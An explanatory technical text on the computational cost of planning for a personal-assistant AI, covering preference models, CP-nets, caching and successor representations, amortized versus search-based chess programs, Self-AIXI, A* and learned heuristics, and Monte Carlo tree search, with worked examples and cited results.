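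To determine how many connections can exist before planning becomes intractable, Camara draws a graph with an edge between any two choices whose effects on utility can't be separated. The Hadwiger number of this graph is the size of the largest group of mutually connected nodes that deleting nodes and merging neighbours can produce. A rational and tractable agent needs a utility function for which this number grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. This result assumes a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, roughly that certain logic puzzles take exponential time even with a precomputed hint for each puzzle length. Conversely, when the number grows that slowly, a version of dynamic programming that may use such hints maximises expected utility in polynomial time on freely combinable menus.

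These theorems don't contradict the 24-minute calculation in the table, even though a score based on hours worked treats the hours as interchangeable and need not be a sum. In that calculation, the planner only has to remember one running total. In Camara's menus, each chance event affects many choices, and its outcome is unknown until all the choices have been made, so a planner would need a running total for every event. If nothing is uncertain and more of everything is better, making each choice separately is optimal even when utility is not a sum. The theorems also describe how computation grows over all possible menus, and Camara acknowledges that a restricted set of menus may be easier.

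### When consistency costs too much

An agent whose true preferences don't fit these forms can't tractably maximise them exactly. It could act on simpler preferences, which would keep its choices consistent, or use an approximate method that makes its choices look inconsistent. Camara proves that the approximate method can be much better.

His proof uses choices like these. A wheel has 14 equally likely positions, and every hour for 12 hours a person picks either a private ticket or a shared ticket. A private ticket pays one point if the wheel lands on a single position, which is different for each hour. A shared ticket pays one point if the wheel lands on either of two positions, which are the same for every hour. One spin at the end of the day settles all the tickets, and the person's satisfaction is the square root of their total points.

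Someone who decides each hour separately always takes the shared ticket, because it is twice as likely to win. This gives 12 points with probability 2/14, for an expected satisfaction of about 0.49. A greedy method picks the ticket that adds most to those already chosen, ignoring later hours. It takes a shared ticket first, then private tickets for the rest of the day. A second shared ticket would add only $\sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.41$ at each of its two positions, while a private ticket adds 1 at a new position. The greedy method wins one point at 13 of the 14 positions, for an expected satisfaction of 0.93, which is the best possible. With 100 hours and 102 positions, separate decisions give 0.20 and the greedy method gives 0.99.

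For preferences such as this square root, Camara shows that a rational and tractable agent can guarantee only a share of the best possible result that falls towards zero as the number of choices grows. This theorem also needs a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible result. The greedy agent's choices look irrational from outside because no continuous utility function would produce them, even though its goal never changes. An agent can also compute both the consistent choice and the greedy one and keep the better, so it never does worse than the consistent choice.

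The guarantee of one half requires diminishing returns, meaning that each addition is worth less the more the person already has. Many activities in a day are instead worth more in combination. Buying ingredients may be worthless without cooking afterwards, so a method that ignores later hours would assign no value to the shopping.

### Preferences as a graph

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to assign each a number, as a utility function does. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to plan with such statements. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a graph with a node for each feature of an outcome. Arrows lead to a feature from its parents, the features that affect the person's preference about it. Each feature has a table that ranks its values, other things equal, for every combination of its parents' values.

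One of their examples is a dinner with three features:

| Feature | Preference |
|---|---|
| Main course | Meat over fish |
| Soup | With meat, fish soup over vegetable soup; with fish, vegetable soup over fish soup |
| Wine | With fish soup, white over red; with vegetable soup, red over white |

The arrows run from the main course to the soup and from the soup to the wine. To find the best dinner, a computer follows the arrows and gives each feature its preferred value: meat, then fish soup, then white wine. If the restaurant has run out of meat, the same procedure gives fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The procedure visits each feature once, so its running time grows linearly with the number of features. It works for any acyclic network, meaning one where no path of arrows leads back to its start.

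Comparing two given dinners can be much harder. Is meat with fish soup and red wine better than fish with fish soup and white wine? A proof has to lead from the second dinner to the first by changing one feature at a time, with each change an improvement according to the tables:

1. Start with fish, fish soup and white wine.
2. Change to vegetable soup, which is better with fish.
3. Change to red wine, which is better with vegetable soup.
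4. Change the main course to meat.
5. Change back to fish soup, which is better with meat.

Both dinners have the same soup, but the proof has to change it and change it back, because red wine is an improvement only with vegetable soup. Proofs in larger networks may need many such temporary changes. For some pairs there is no proof in either direction. For example, the network doesn't determine whether the person prefers meat with vegetable soup and white wine or fish with vegetable soup and red wine.

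Finding the sequence of changes is itself a planning problem, in which every line of a table supplies possible actions. For features with two values, Boutilier and colleagues prove that the problem takes quadratic time if the network is a tree, with at most one parent per feature. It is NP-complete for acyclic networks with at most one directed path between any two features, so comparison in acyclic networks is NP-hard in general. If cycles are allowed, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) showed this by translating STRIPS planning into preferences. Comparing two outcomes can therefore be as hard as the planning problems in Bylander's theorem.

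An assistant that can freely choose every feature doesn't need such comparisons. It may need them when the calendar rules out the ideal day and several imperfect ones remain. If it only has to list $m$ possible days in an order that doesn't contradict an acyclic network, a quicker method takes time proportional to $n m^2$, where $n$ is the number of features. CP-nets also don't represent uncertainty or sequences of actions. The network identifies the ideal day, but a planner still has to find actions that bring it about.

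### Neural networks as scorers

A planner can use dynamic programming if the preference model adds up the scores of single steps. A neural network that gives the whole day a single score generally doesn't allow this. Each layer mixes the outputs of the previous one, so the effect of going to the gym at six on the score may depend on every other hour. In Camara's graph, every pair of hours could have an edge between them.

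A short construction shows that finding the input with the highest score is NP-hard, even for a network with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs. It uses 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each condition joins three statements with "or" and the question is whether all the conditions can hold together. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this puzzle is NP-hard. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false or $x_3$ is true", the network needs one unit that computes

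$$\max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - x_3).$$

Each unit outputs 1 if its condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's score is minus the sum of these outputs, so its maximum is zero exactly when some input satisfies every condition. Finding the best input therefore solves the puzzle.

A network trained on a person's judgments may be much easier to maximise than this one. A planner can improve a plan step by step, keeping each change that raises the score. But it may stop at a plan that scores higher than all similar plans and lower than a very different one.

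Each evaluation takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. With a million weights, that is about two million operations, which a modern processor can do in under a millisecond. Large language models used as scorers need far more computation because they repeat this work for every token, or word fragment, of the text. A model with seven billion weights needs about seven trillion operations to score a 500-token description of a day. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second would take 0.07 seconds to score one day and about 2,200 years to score all $10^{12}$ days.

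### Whether people's preferences fit the cheap forms

Goldsmith and colleagues give a simple case that no acyclic CP-net can express. A diner prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine. Each choice depends on the other, so the network's arrows form a cycle, although the preferences are consistent. Goldsmith and colleagues also note that, for yes-or-no features, acyclic networks fit only an exponentially small share of all possible rankings. The diner example is better evidence that the restriction matters in practice, since probably nobody has most of those rankings. Camara's result about investors raises a similar problem, because many people do care about risk.

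Boutilier and colleagues reply that acyclic networks were natural and effective in systems for presenting web pages and medical records, and that they found it hard to think of intuitively reasonable cyclic ones. Designers' experience with a few applications doesn't show how people rank whole days. Boutilier and colleagues also suggest merging features that depend on each other. The diner's wine and main course could become one feature with four values, which removes the cycle. But the tables grow exponentially as more features are merged.

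A planner may also be able to use a form that needs less computation if it approximates the preferences closely enough. Suppose a day's true score is a sum over hours plus an interaction term between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The day with the highest sum then scores at most $2\varepsilon$ less than the best day, because the interactions can lower its score by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise the best day's score by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound can be large even when each interaction is small. Twelve hours form 66 pairs, and if each pair can contribute up to 0.1 points in either direction, the bound on the loss is 13.2 points. If only neighbouring hours interact, the planner can avoid the loss altogether by keeping track of the previous activity, which takes 20 minutes.

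Experiments cited by Camara found that people often bracket their choices. This is weak evidence that their preferences are nearly independent, because someone who cares about the whole day may still plan each hour separately to save effort.

A designer can test the preference model for interactions between hours. If two hours are independent, the effect on the score of changing both is the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Testing every pair of changes to one typical day takes 5,455 evaluations, or about five and a half seconds at a millisecond each. If the result for a pair differs greatly from the sum, the planner should decide those two hours together. A small difference is less informative, because the hours may still interact on days unlike the one tested.

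## Storing and reusing the results of earlier planning

With 1,000 states at each hour and a score summed over steps, the assistant needs two minutes to plan a day. If it starts from scratch every morning, it spends most of that time repeating calculations from the day before. Caching means storing results for reuse. A planner can cache several kinds of results, which differ in how usable they remain when the person or the world changes.

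### What a planner can store

Chess programs store the results for positions they have already searched. The same moves in a different order often lead to the same position, which players call a transposition. Programmers therefore call the store a transposition table. An entry holds the position's value, the depth of the search that produced it, and usually the best move found. When the position comes up again, the program can reuse the value if the old search was at least as deep as the one it needs now.

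The assistant can store the values of states in the same way, filling in the table only for the combinations of hour and state that the search reaches. Dynamic programming fills in all 12,000 combinations. If the search reaches only 2,000 of them, the table takes 20 seconds to build instead of 120.

To choose an action from a table of state values, the planner still has to run the world model one step ahead for each of the ten options and compare the results. It can avoid this by storing a value for every action in every state, which takes 120,000 numbers instead of 12,000. The stored values also rank the actions in each state. At six o'clock in the earlier example, the gym was worth 6.2 and going home was worth 5, so if the person has lost their gym card, the planner can immediately switch to going home, the second-best option.

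A stored policy keeps only the chosen action, "gym". It takes the least space, but it omits the second choice and how close the decision was. When there are too many states to list in a table, engineers can train a neural network on the results of many searches, so that it also returns an action in states that no search has covered.

### Predictions kept apart from their worth

All these stored results mix facts about the world with the person's preferences. The number 6.2 doesn't reveal how much of it came from the workout and how much from the quiet hour afterwards, so if the person tires of workouts, the planner can't correct it. The successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, avoids this by storing how often each state will occur and leaving the scores out. For a policy $\pi$, it is

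$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{1}(s_{t+k}=s')\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big], \qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,s')\,R(s').$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the agent is in state $s'$ at that step and zero otherwise. For a single day there is no discounting and the sum stops in the evening, so $M^\pi(s,s')$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Multiplying each of these numbers by the state's score $R(s')$ and adding the products gives the value of the policy starting from $s$.

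A planner can also store these expected counts for each action, and it can count kinds of events instead of single states. For the six o'clock decision, they might be:

| Expected number that evening | Go to the gym | Go home |
|---|---|---|
| Workouts | 0.8 | 0 |
| Trips to a closed gym | 0.2 | 0 |
| Quiet hours at home | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a workout scores 4.5, a trip to a closed gym 0.5 and a quiet hour 2.5. Going to the gym is then worth 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 2.5 = 6.2, and going home is worth 5, as before. If the score for a workout falls to 2.5, going to the gym is worth 4.6, and the planner needs only a few multiplications, and no simulation, to switch to going home.

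Stored counts can mislead the planner when a change in preferences changes the best policy, because the values computed from them are correct only for the old one. Suppose the person comes to love the cinema, which was never part of the old policy. At seven o'clock, if the person is already in town, the planner compares the actions directly and picks the cinema. But at six o'clock, the stored counts for "go into town" still come from the old policy, in which the person goes shopping there. They include no cinema visits, so the cinema's new score has no effect on that decision. A planner can reduce this problem by storing counts for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. This does at least as well as the best stored policy, but it may still miss a better one.

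Average counts also don't contain enough information to score plans under every preference. An average of one workout may mean exactly one every evening, or two on half the evenings and none on the rest. Someone who gives an extra point to the first workout of the day would score these two schedules differently. The counts also become wrong if the gym closes for good, whatever the scores are.

The full table is also large. With 1,000 states in each of 12 hours, it covers 66 million pairs of an earlier and a later state. Storing counts of ten kinds of activity for each state and action takes only 1.2 million numbers, but the planner can reuse them after preferences change only if the new score is a weighted sum of those ten counts.

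### When a table pays for itself

Suppose the assistant now uses a quick search that takes four seconds every morning. The table takes 120 seconds to build, and looking up an action takes practically no time. It therefore pays for itself after 120 / 4 = 30 days, if the preferences have not changed by then. In general, the number of uses needed is

$$n = \frac{\text{cost of building}}{\text{cost of one search} - \text{cost of one lookup}}.$$

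If the person's preferences change every three weeks and the assistant rebuilds the table each time, building takes an average of 5.7 seconds a day, which is more than searching would take. If the plan goes wrong three times a day and the assistant has to search again each time, searching takes 16 seconds a day, and after about a week the table has saved as much time as it took to build.

At a millisecond per plan, a four-second search scores 4,000 of the $10^{12}$ possible days, while the table gives the best action, according to the two models, in every state it covers. The timing of the computation may also matter, because the assistant can build a table overnight, while a person who has just missed a train doesn't want to wait for a search.

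### Training a network to imitate a search

AI researchers use the term direct optimization for computing an answer to the present problem when it arises, as a search does. Amortized optimization means learning a function from many solved problems and then evaluating that function on new ones. If $U(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in situation $s$, the two are

$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_a U(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi^*=\arg\min_\varphi \sum_i L\big(f_\varphi(s_i),\,a^*_i\big).$$

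The second formula chooses the weights $\varphi$ of a network $f$ to minimize the difference, measured by $L$, between its outputs and the known solutions $a^*_i$. After training, the planner only needs to evaluate $f_{\varphi^*}(s)$. An assistant that writes messages can use direct optimization, producing twenty drafts and using the preference model to pick one. Alternatively, engineers can train the assistant on the preference model's scores until its first draft is usually good.

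In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search a network can learn to replace. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. At 50 milliseconds each, the resulting 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about 24 years.

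They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict these values. The largest had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, it predicts the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the highest, without looking at the opponent's replies. Memorizing the training data would not be enough to play well, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in it.

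The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest the gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings are well above those in over-the-board chess and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

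The comparison with engines that search is clearer, because Ruoss and colleagues had the programs play 400 games against each other in every pairing:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network without search | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
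| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |

Stockfish produced the training data, spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move. By the usual rating formula, the transformer would score about 9% against Stockfish at this setting. A position has around 30 legal moves, so Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to evaluate them all. Even if running the network took no computation, it would have to choose more than 500 million moves to save as much computation as the labelling took.

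The stored values leave out information, which causes two weaknesses. The network's input doesn't include the game's history, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which is a draw. The training data also gave every forced win a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this second problem by consulting Stockfish when the five best moves all looked certain to win, so the program that played people still used some search.

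Later work has not closed the gap. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the three transformers against Stockfish on another scale, at 2,403, 2,505 and 2,584. The middle-sized one, with 136 million parameters, came out ahead of the largest, so making the network bigger may not help much further. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a single network was rated 1,658 when it played its first choice and 3,251 when it guided 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Because the network stayed the same, this is better evidence for the value of search than a comparison of different programs. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

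Part of the shortfall may come from imitation itself. Leela's released network learned from how often a search visited each move, and Miłosz and colleagues point out that this differs from learning which move wins when no search will follow. The training games also came from a player that searched, while a weaker player without search reaches different positions. Miłosz and colleagues continued training the network on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its puzzle accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. This suggests that the mismatch is real but that correcting it this way helps only a little.

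### Whether an agent can do without search

Some AI safety researchers expect highly capable systems to work mainly by amortized optimization. They argue that the number of possible plans explodes in rich environments, and that complexity theory rules out solving this problem with better search algorithms. They also see a difference in safety. A direct optimizer with more computing power may find a plan unlike anything it has done before, so almost everything depends on the score it maximises. An amortized optimizer tends to stay closer to the solutions it learned from, so its designers can also influence it by choosing its training data.

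Critics reply that people are quite good at searching when a new problem requires it, and that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, searches successfully with a neural-network world model. Defenders of the original view answer that people first use abstractions to simplify a problem, then search only the simplified version.

Complexity theory supports amortization less clearly than the first argument implies. If a network of polynomial size could return the best plan for every problem of a given length, evaluating it would solve NP-hard problems quickly. Specialists think such networks don't exist, in which case no amount of training could produce one. So the theorems limit stored answers as well as searches. Amortization can still be very useful when new problems resemble the training problems, but so can a search that exploits their common structure.

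Small errors in a learned world model grow over a long plan, and faster search doesn't correct them. It only finds the best plan under wrong predictions. Replanning after each step reduces this problem, but it doesn't help a planner that must predict conditions a month ahead to choose its next action.

The safety argument also depends on the trained network not searching internally. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that Leela's network represents the best future moves before choosing a move, so training on the results of a search can apparently produce something like looking ahead. An amortized system may therefore also find unfamiliar plans, so knowing that a system is amortized is not enough to predict how it will behave in a new situation.

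It isn't established that capable agents must combine search with learned answers. In chess, the combination is far stronger than the network alone. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both of which search with the help of networks. These ratings come from a different pool of players, so they can't be directly compared with the 2895 rating. But chess provides exact rules and a very fast simulator, and a planner with an unreliable world model may gain much less from searching.

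### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

AIXI, the ideal agent that plans over every computable world, assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, so it has to search for those actions too. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace this search with a prediction of what the agent will do. Their agent, Self-AIXI, assigns weights to candidate worlds $\nu$ and also to candidate policies $\pi$ that might describe its own behaviour. After a history $h$ it chooses

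$$a = \arg\max_{a}\; \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi\mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\; Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in world $\nu$ and then following policy $\pi$. The weights $w$ and $\omega$ depend on how well each world and each policy has predicted the history so far. The formula maximizes only over the present action, whereas AIXI also maximizes over actions at every future step.

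The agent chooses an action at least as good as its predicted behaviour. This action becomes part of the history, and policies that predicted it gain weight. The next time the agent evaluates a plan, its prediction of its own later behaviour includes any improvement, so the results of earlier choices accumulate in the self-prediction.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and the best possible value, both calculated using its own mixture of worlds, shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that the real world is among the candidate worlds and that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the candidate policies. The second assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the agent's policy depends on the list of candidates. They also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its future losses after any action it might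 take are not much larger than after the actions it does take. They conjecture that this last assumption holds except in exotic cases.

The condition could fail if, for example, an agent has never bought ingredients and wrongly predicts that it would order a takeaway even if it did. Buying ingredients then looks worthless, so it never buys any and never finds out that it would have cooked. Its predictions about what it actually does are all correct, but its evening would have been better if it had cooked.

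An agent can avoid this problem by occasionally acting at random. Kim and Lee (2026) proved in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that a version of Self-AIXI that does this eventually performs within a small margin of the optimum, without the off-policy assumption. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random. The proof still requires the agent's own policy to be among the candidates.

None of these proofs shows that the agent saves computation. Self-AIXI is as uncomputable as AIXI for the largest class of worlds, and calculating its formula directly would require evaluating every candidate policy. Catt and colleagues tested a computable approximation, which beat a similar approximation of AIXI in three small environments and matched it in two others. These results mildly support the idea, but they provide little evidence about problems as large as planning a person's day.

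Kim and Lee also define AIQI, an agent that has no world model and directly predicts its future reward from each action. It approaches the optimum when it learns from its own behaviour. But they prove that it can fail when it learns from a history produced by another policy, because it then picks the actions that would be best if that policy made all the later decisions. An assistant that learned action values by watching a person's old routine could make the same mistake.

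### When a stored answer is out of date

A stored answer is only as good as the preferences and world model that produced it. An outdated policy, like the one that still returns "gym", returns an answer just as quickly as a current one. Avoiding errors from outdated policies is the main reason to keep the ability to search, even when stored answers are usually right.

The simplest remedy is to rebuild all the stored results regularly. The assistant can do this every night while the person sleeps, since rebuilding its table takes two minutes. Nightly rebuilding isn't possible when the answers took 24 years of engine time, as in the chess experiment. Because chess has fixed rules and a fixed goal, that experiment doesn't show how quickly a stored policy becomes outdated in a person's life.

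Rebuilding only part of a table can take much less time than rebuilding all of it. The value of a state depends only on what happens from then on, so a change in the scores at ten in the morning affects only the table for eight, nine and ten o'clock. Recomputing those three hours takes 30 seconds. A change at six in the evening affects eleven of the twelve hours, but often only a few states in each. If the gym's score falls, only states where the gym was the best option lose value. If there are 100 of those at six o'clock, revising them takes one second. The planner then works backwards, revising only states that can lead to them, and stops when the values no longer change. A rise in the gym's score requires more checking, because the gym may now be the best option in states where it wasn't before.

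A planner can also store the 120,000 next states it predicted when it first built the table. If the preferences change, it only has to rescore these states and repeat the additions and comparisons, without running the world model again. This gives the best policy for the new preferences, which the successor representation alone cannot guarantee.

Neural networks don't allow such local repairs, because all their answers share the same weights. When Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's network further on puzzles alone, it solved more puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play. In their self-play experiments, training mostly helped with winning moves that the network had already ranked second or third, and it recovered none that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. The goal in chess stayed the same, so these results are only indirect evidence about changed preferences,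 but they suggest that further training may not easily bring back an activity that a stored policy has almost ruled out.

A planner has to detect a change before it can repair a stored result. It can store the conditions under which each result holds. In the six o'clock example, the gym remains the best choice as long as its immediate score falls by less than 1.2 points and the probability that it is open stays above 50%. The planner doesn't need to redo that decision for changes within these limits, although they may affect the values it uses for decisions earlier in the day.

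The assistant can also compare its predictions with what happens. If the gym is open on 80% of days and closures are independent, the chance of finding it closed on three given visits is 0.8%, so three closures in a row are good evidence that something has changed. With a visit every day, rebuilding after three closures in a row would still lead to about two false alarms a year, each requiring at most two minutes of rebuilding. If the gym has shut down, the person makes three wasted trips before the assistant reacts. Reacting after two closures would avoid one of these trips but raise more false alarms.

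Changes in preferences are harder to detect, because a person who follows the stored plan provides little evidence about the alternatives. The assistant can occasionally ask the person to compare two days. If the preference model gave an 88% chance that the person would prefer the day with the gym, and the person picks the other day three times in a row, the estimate is probably out of date. These checks require stored values or predictions. If the assistant stored only a policy with the action "gym", it has no prediction to test and has to wait for the person to object.

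## Learned estimates that guide search

A planner can use what it has learned to shorten a search, as well as to replace one with a stored answer. A heuristic is a quick estimate that the planner uses to choose which options to examine first or ignore. It may be a rule that a programmer wrote, such as the straight-line distance to a destination, or a neural network trained on earlier results. A bad heuristic can slow the search or make it miss the best plan, though some methods guarantee that the search will still find the best plan.

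### A* and optimistic estimates

A* (pronounced "A star") dates from 1968 and finds the cheapest path from a starting state to a goal. It gives every state $n$ that it reaches the number

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is a heuristic estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. As Asai (2025) explains in *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning*, planners of this type keep a list of states they have reached but not yet examined. A* repeatedly takes the state with the lowest $f$ from the list, works out which states can follow it, and adds those to the list. It stops when the state it takes is a goal.

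Suppose someone wants to buy groceries on the way home and arrive as early as possible. The shop is 10 minutes from the office and, because of roadworks, 40 minutes from home. The market is 15 minutes from the office and 20 minutes from home. The heuristic is the driving time home on empty roads, which is 12 minutes from the shop and 15 from the market.

1. Starting at the office, A* adds the shop with $f = 10 + 12 = 22$ and the market with $f = 15 + 15 = 30$.
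2. It examines the shop and finds a way home that takes 50 minutes.
3. The market's 30 is lower than 50, so it examines the market and finds a way home that takes 35 minutes.
4. Nothing on the list is lower than 35, so it returns the route through the market.

If the estimate for the market had been 40 minutes instead of 15, its $f$ would have been 55, and A* would have returned the 50-minute route. Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* that a single overestimate can have this effect.

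A heuristic that never exceeds the true remaining cost is called admissible, and with an admissible heuristic A* always returns a cheapest path. To see why, let $C^*$ be the cost of the cheapest path, and suppose A* were about to return a path that costs more. Some state on the cheapest path would still be on the list. Its $g$ is the true cost of getting there along that path and its $h$ is at most the true cost of the rest, so its $f$ is at most $C^*$. A* would therefore have taken that state first. (This assumes that A* re-examines a state when it finds a cheaper way to reach it.)

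The assistant can convert the score it maximizes into a cost to minimize. If no hour can score more than 10 points, the cost of an hour is 10 minus its score. An admissible heuristic then never underestimates the best score possible for the rest of the day. For example, the planner could assume that each remaining hour earns the highest score any option can have at that hour, whether or not the person could get there in time.

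An admissible estimate guarantees that A* finds an optimal plan, but not that it finds one quickly. An estimate of zero everywhere is admissible, but it turns A* into Dijkstra's algorithm, which examines every state closer to the start than the goal is. A perfect estimate would lead A* straight along an optimal path. But Bylander's theorem makes it very unlikely that such an estimate can be computed quickly for every planning problem, because planning would then be easy.

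Weighted A* gives up some quality for speed by using $f(n) = g(n) + w\,h(n)$ with a weight $w$ greater than one, which favours states that seem close to the goal. With $w = 2.5$, the shop's $f$ is 10 + 30 = 40 and the market's is 15 + 37.5 = 52.5. After examining the shop, the planner has a 50-minute route on its list. Because 50 is less than 52.5, it returns that route without examining the market. Skipping the market saves one step but makes the route 15 minutes longer.

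The loss is bounded if $h$ is admissible. For a state on an optimal path, $g + w\,h$ is at most $w\,(g + h)$, which is at most $w\,C^*$. By the same argument as before, the returned path's total is at most $w$ times the minimum, so at most 87.5 minutes in this case. Greedy best-first search ignores $g$ and is often fast, but it has no such bound.

### Learned and machine-written heuristics

One way to get an admissible heuristic is to drop some of the problem's requirements and solve the simpler version exactly. The best solution to the simpler version is always at least as good as the best solution to the real problem. For example, a planner might ignore everything except one errand, find the best way to do it, and use the value of that solution as its estimate.

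An estimate based on a single errand is usually far too low, but adding several estimates can count the same action twice. Suppose the person has to go to the bank and the pharmacy, both in town, and the trip takes 30 minutes. Each simplified problem includes the trip, so the sum is 60 minutes, even though one trip is enough for both errands. Cost partitioning avoids this by dividing each action's cost among the simplified problems. If it assigns 15 minutes of the trip to each errand, the sum is 30 minutes and the estimate remains admissible.

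The best way to divide the costs depends on the current state. A computer can find it in polynomial time, but the calculation is too slow to repeat at every state of a search. Barral and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the best division. The network's last layer forces the shares of each action's cost to add up to one, so poor training can make the estimates too low but never too high. The researchers believe this is the first machine-learned heuristic guaranteed to be admissible. In tests on six domains from the International Planning Competition, searches using the network could examine fewer states than searches using quicker, less exact ways of dividing the costs.

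Most learned heuristics have no such guarantee and are designed for speed. A search may evaluate its heuristic at millions of states, so a heuristic that takes ten times as long to compute is worth using only if it cuts the number of states more than tenfold. According to *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026), a neural network called GOOSE clearly outperformed an earlier learned heuristic in 2023. A year later, simple regression on standard graph features matched or beat such networks with orders of magnitude less computation.

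A language model can also write a heuristic as a program. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave several models a description of a planning domain, two example tasks, and sample heuristics for other domains. Each model wrote 25 heuristics in Python for each of eight domains. The researchers ran each set of 25 on training tasks with greedy best-first search and kept the heuristic that solved the most. They then tested it on 90 new tasks from the same domain, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

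The table compares heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 with $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$, a standard heuristic, and with a search that uses no heuristic. For each state, $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$ quickly finds a plan for a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything, and uses the plan's length as its estimate.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | No heuristic | $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$ | Written by DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
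| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 6 | 24 | 66 |
| Spanner (collecting tools along a corridor) | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 59 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 24 | 31 | 30 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| All eight domains | 120 | 243 | 373 |

The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, the largest had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. The search checks every step, so a faulty heuristic could not produce an invalid plan. But the experiment counted any valid plan as a success, however long, so it is evidence that these heuristics find plans quickly, not that the plans are good. The results also depended on the language model. With a small version of R1, the search solved only 214 tasks, fewer than with $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$.

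### Cutting options at every step

Suppose a learned policy ranks the assistant's ten options at each hour, and the assistant keeps only the top two. This leaves $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ plans, which take about four seconds to score, compared with 32 years for all $10^{12}$. The planner has to rank options at only 4,095 points, so ranking adds little time if it is fast.

Each cut may remove the option that belongs to the best plan. If each cut keeps that option with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, the best plan remains after all twelve cuts with probability $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$. At 0.99 per cut, this probability rises to 0.89. Planning in half-hour steps would require 24 cuts, and at 0.95 per cut the probability would fall to 0.29. Scoring the 16.8 million remaining plans would also take 4.7 hours.

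The best of the 4,096 remaining days may be nearly as good, but the planner can't determine whether it is. A safer method would give most of its computation to the highly ranked options without permanently excluding the others.

### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation and spends more simulations on promising branches. Its best-known use is in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network has two outputs. The policy $P(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ is the right choice in state $s$, and the value $V(s)$ is an estimate of how well things will go from $s$ onwards.

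Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the present state, the program moves down the tree, choosing one action at each state by the rule below, until it reaches a state it has not examined before.
2. **Expansion.** It adds this state to the tree, along with the policy's probabilities for the actions available there.
3. **Evaluation.** The network estimates the state's value. Older versions of the method instead made random moves until the game ended and used the result.
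4. **Backup.** The program goes back up the path it took. For every action on the path, it adds the value to a running total $W(s,a)$ and adds one to a count of visits $N(s,a)$. In games for two players, it reverses the sign of the value at every level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Scheiermann and Konen (2022), in *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning*, give the selection rule of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Leaving out a small constant that matters only before the first visit, it is

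$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ \frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right].$$

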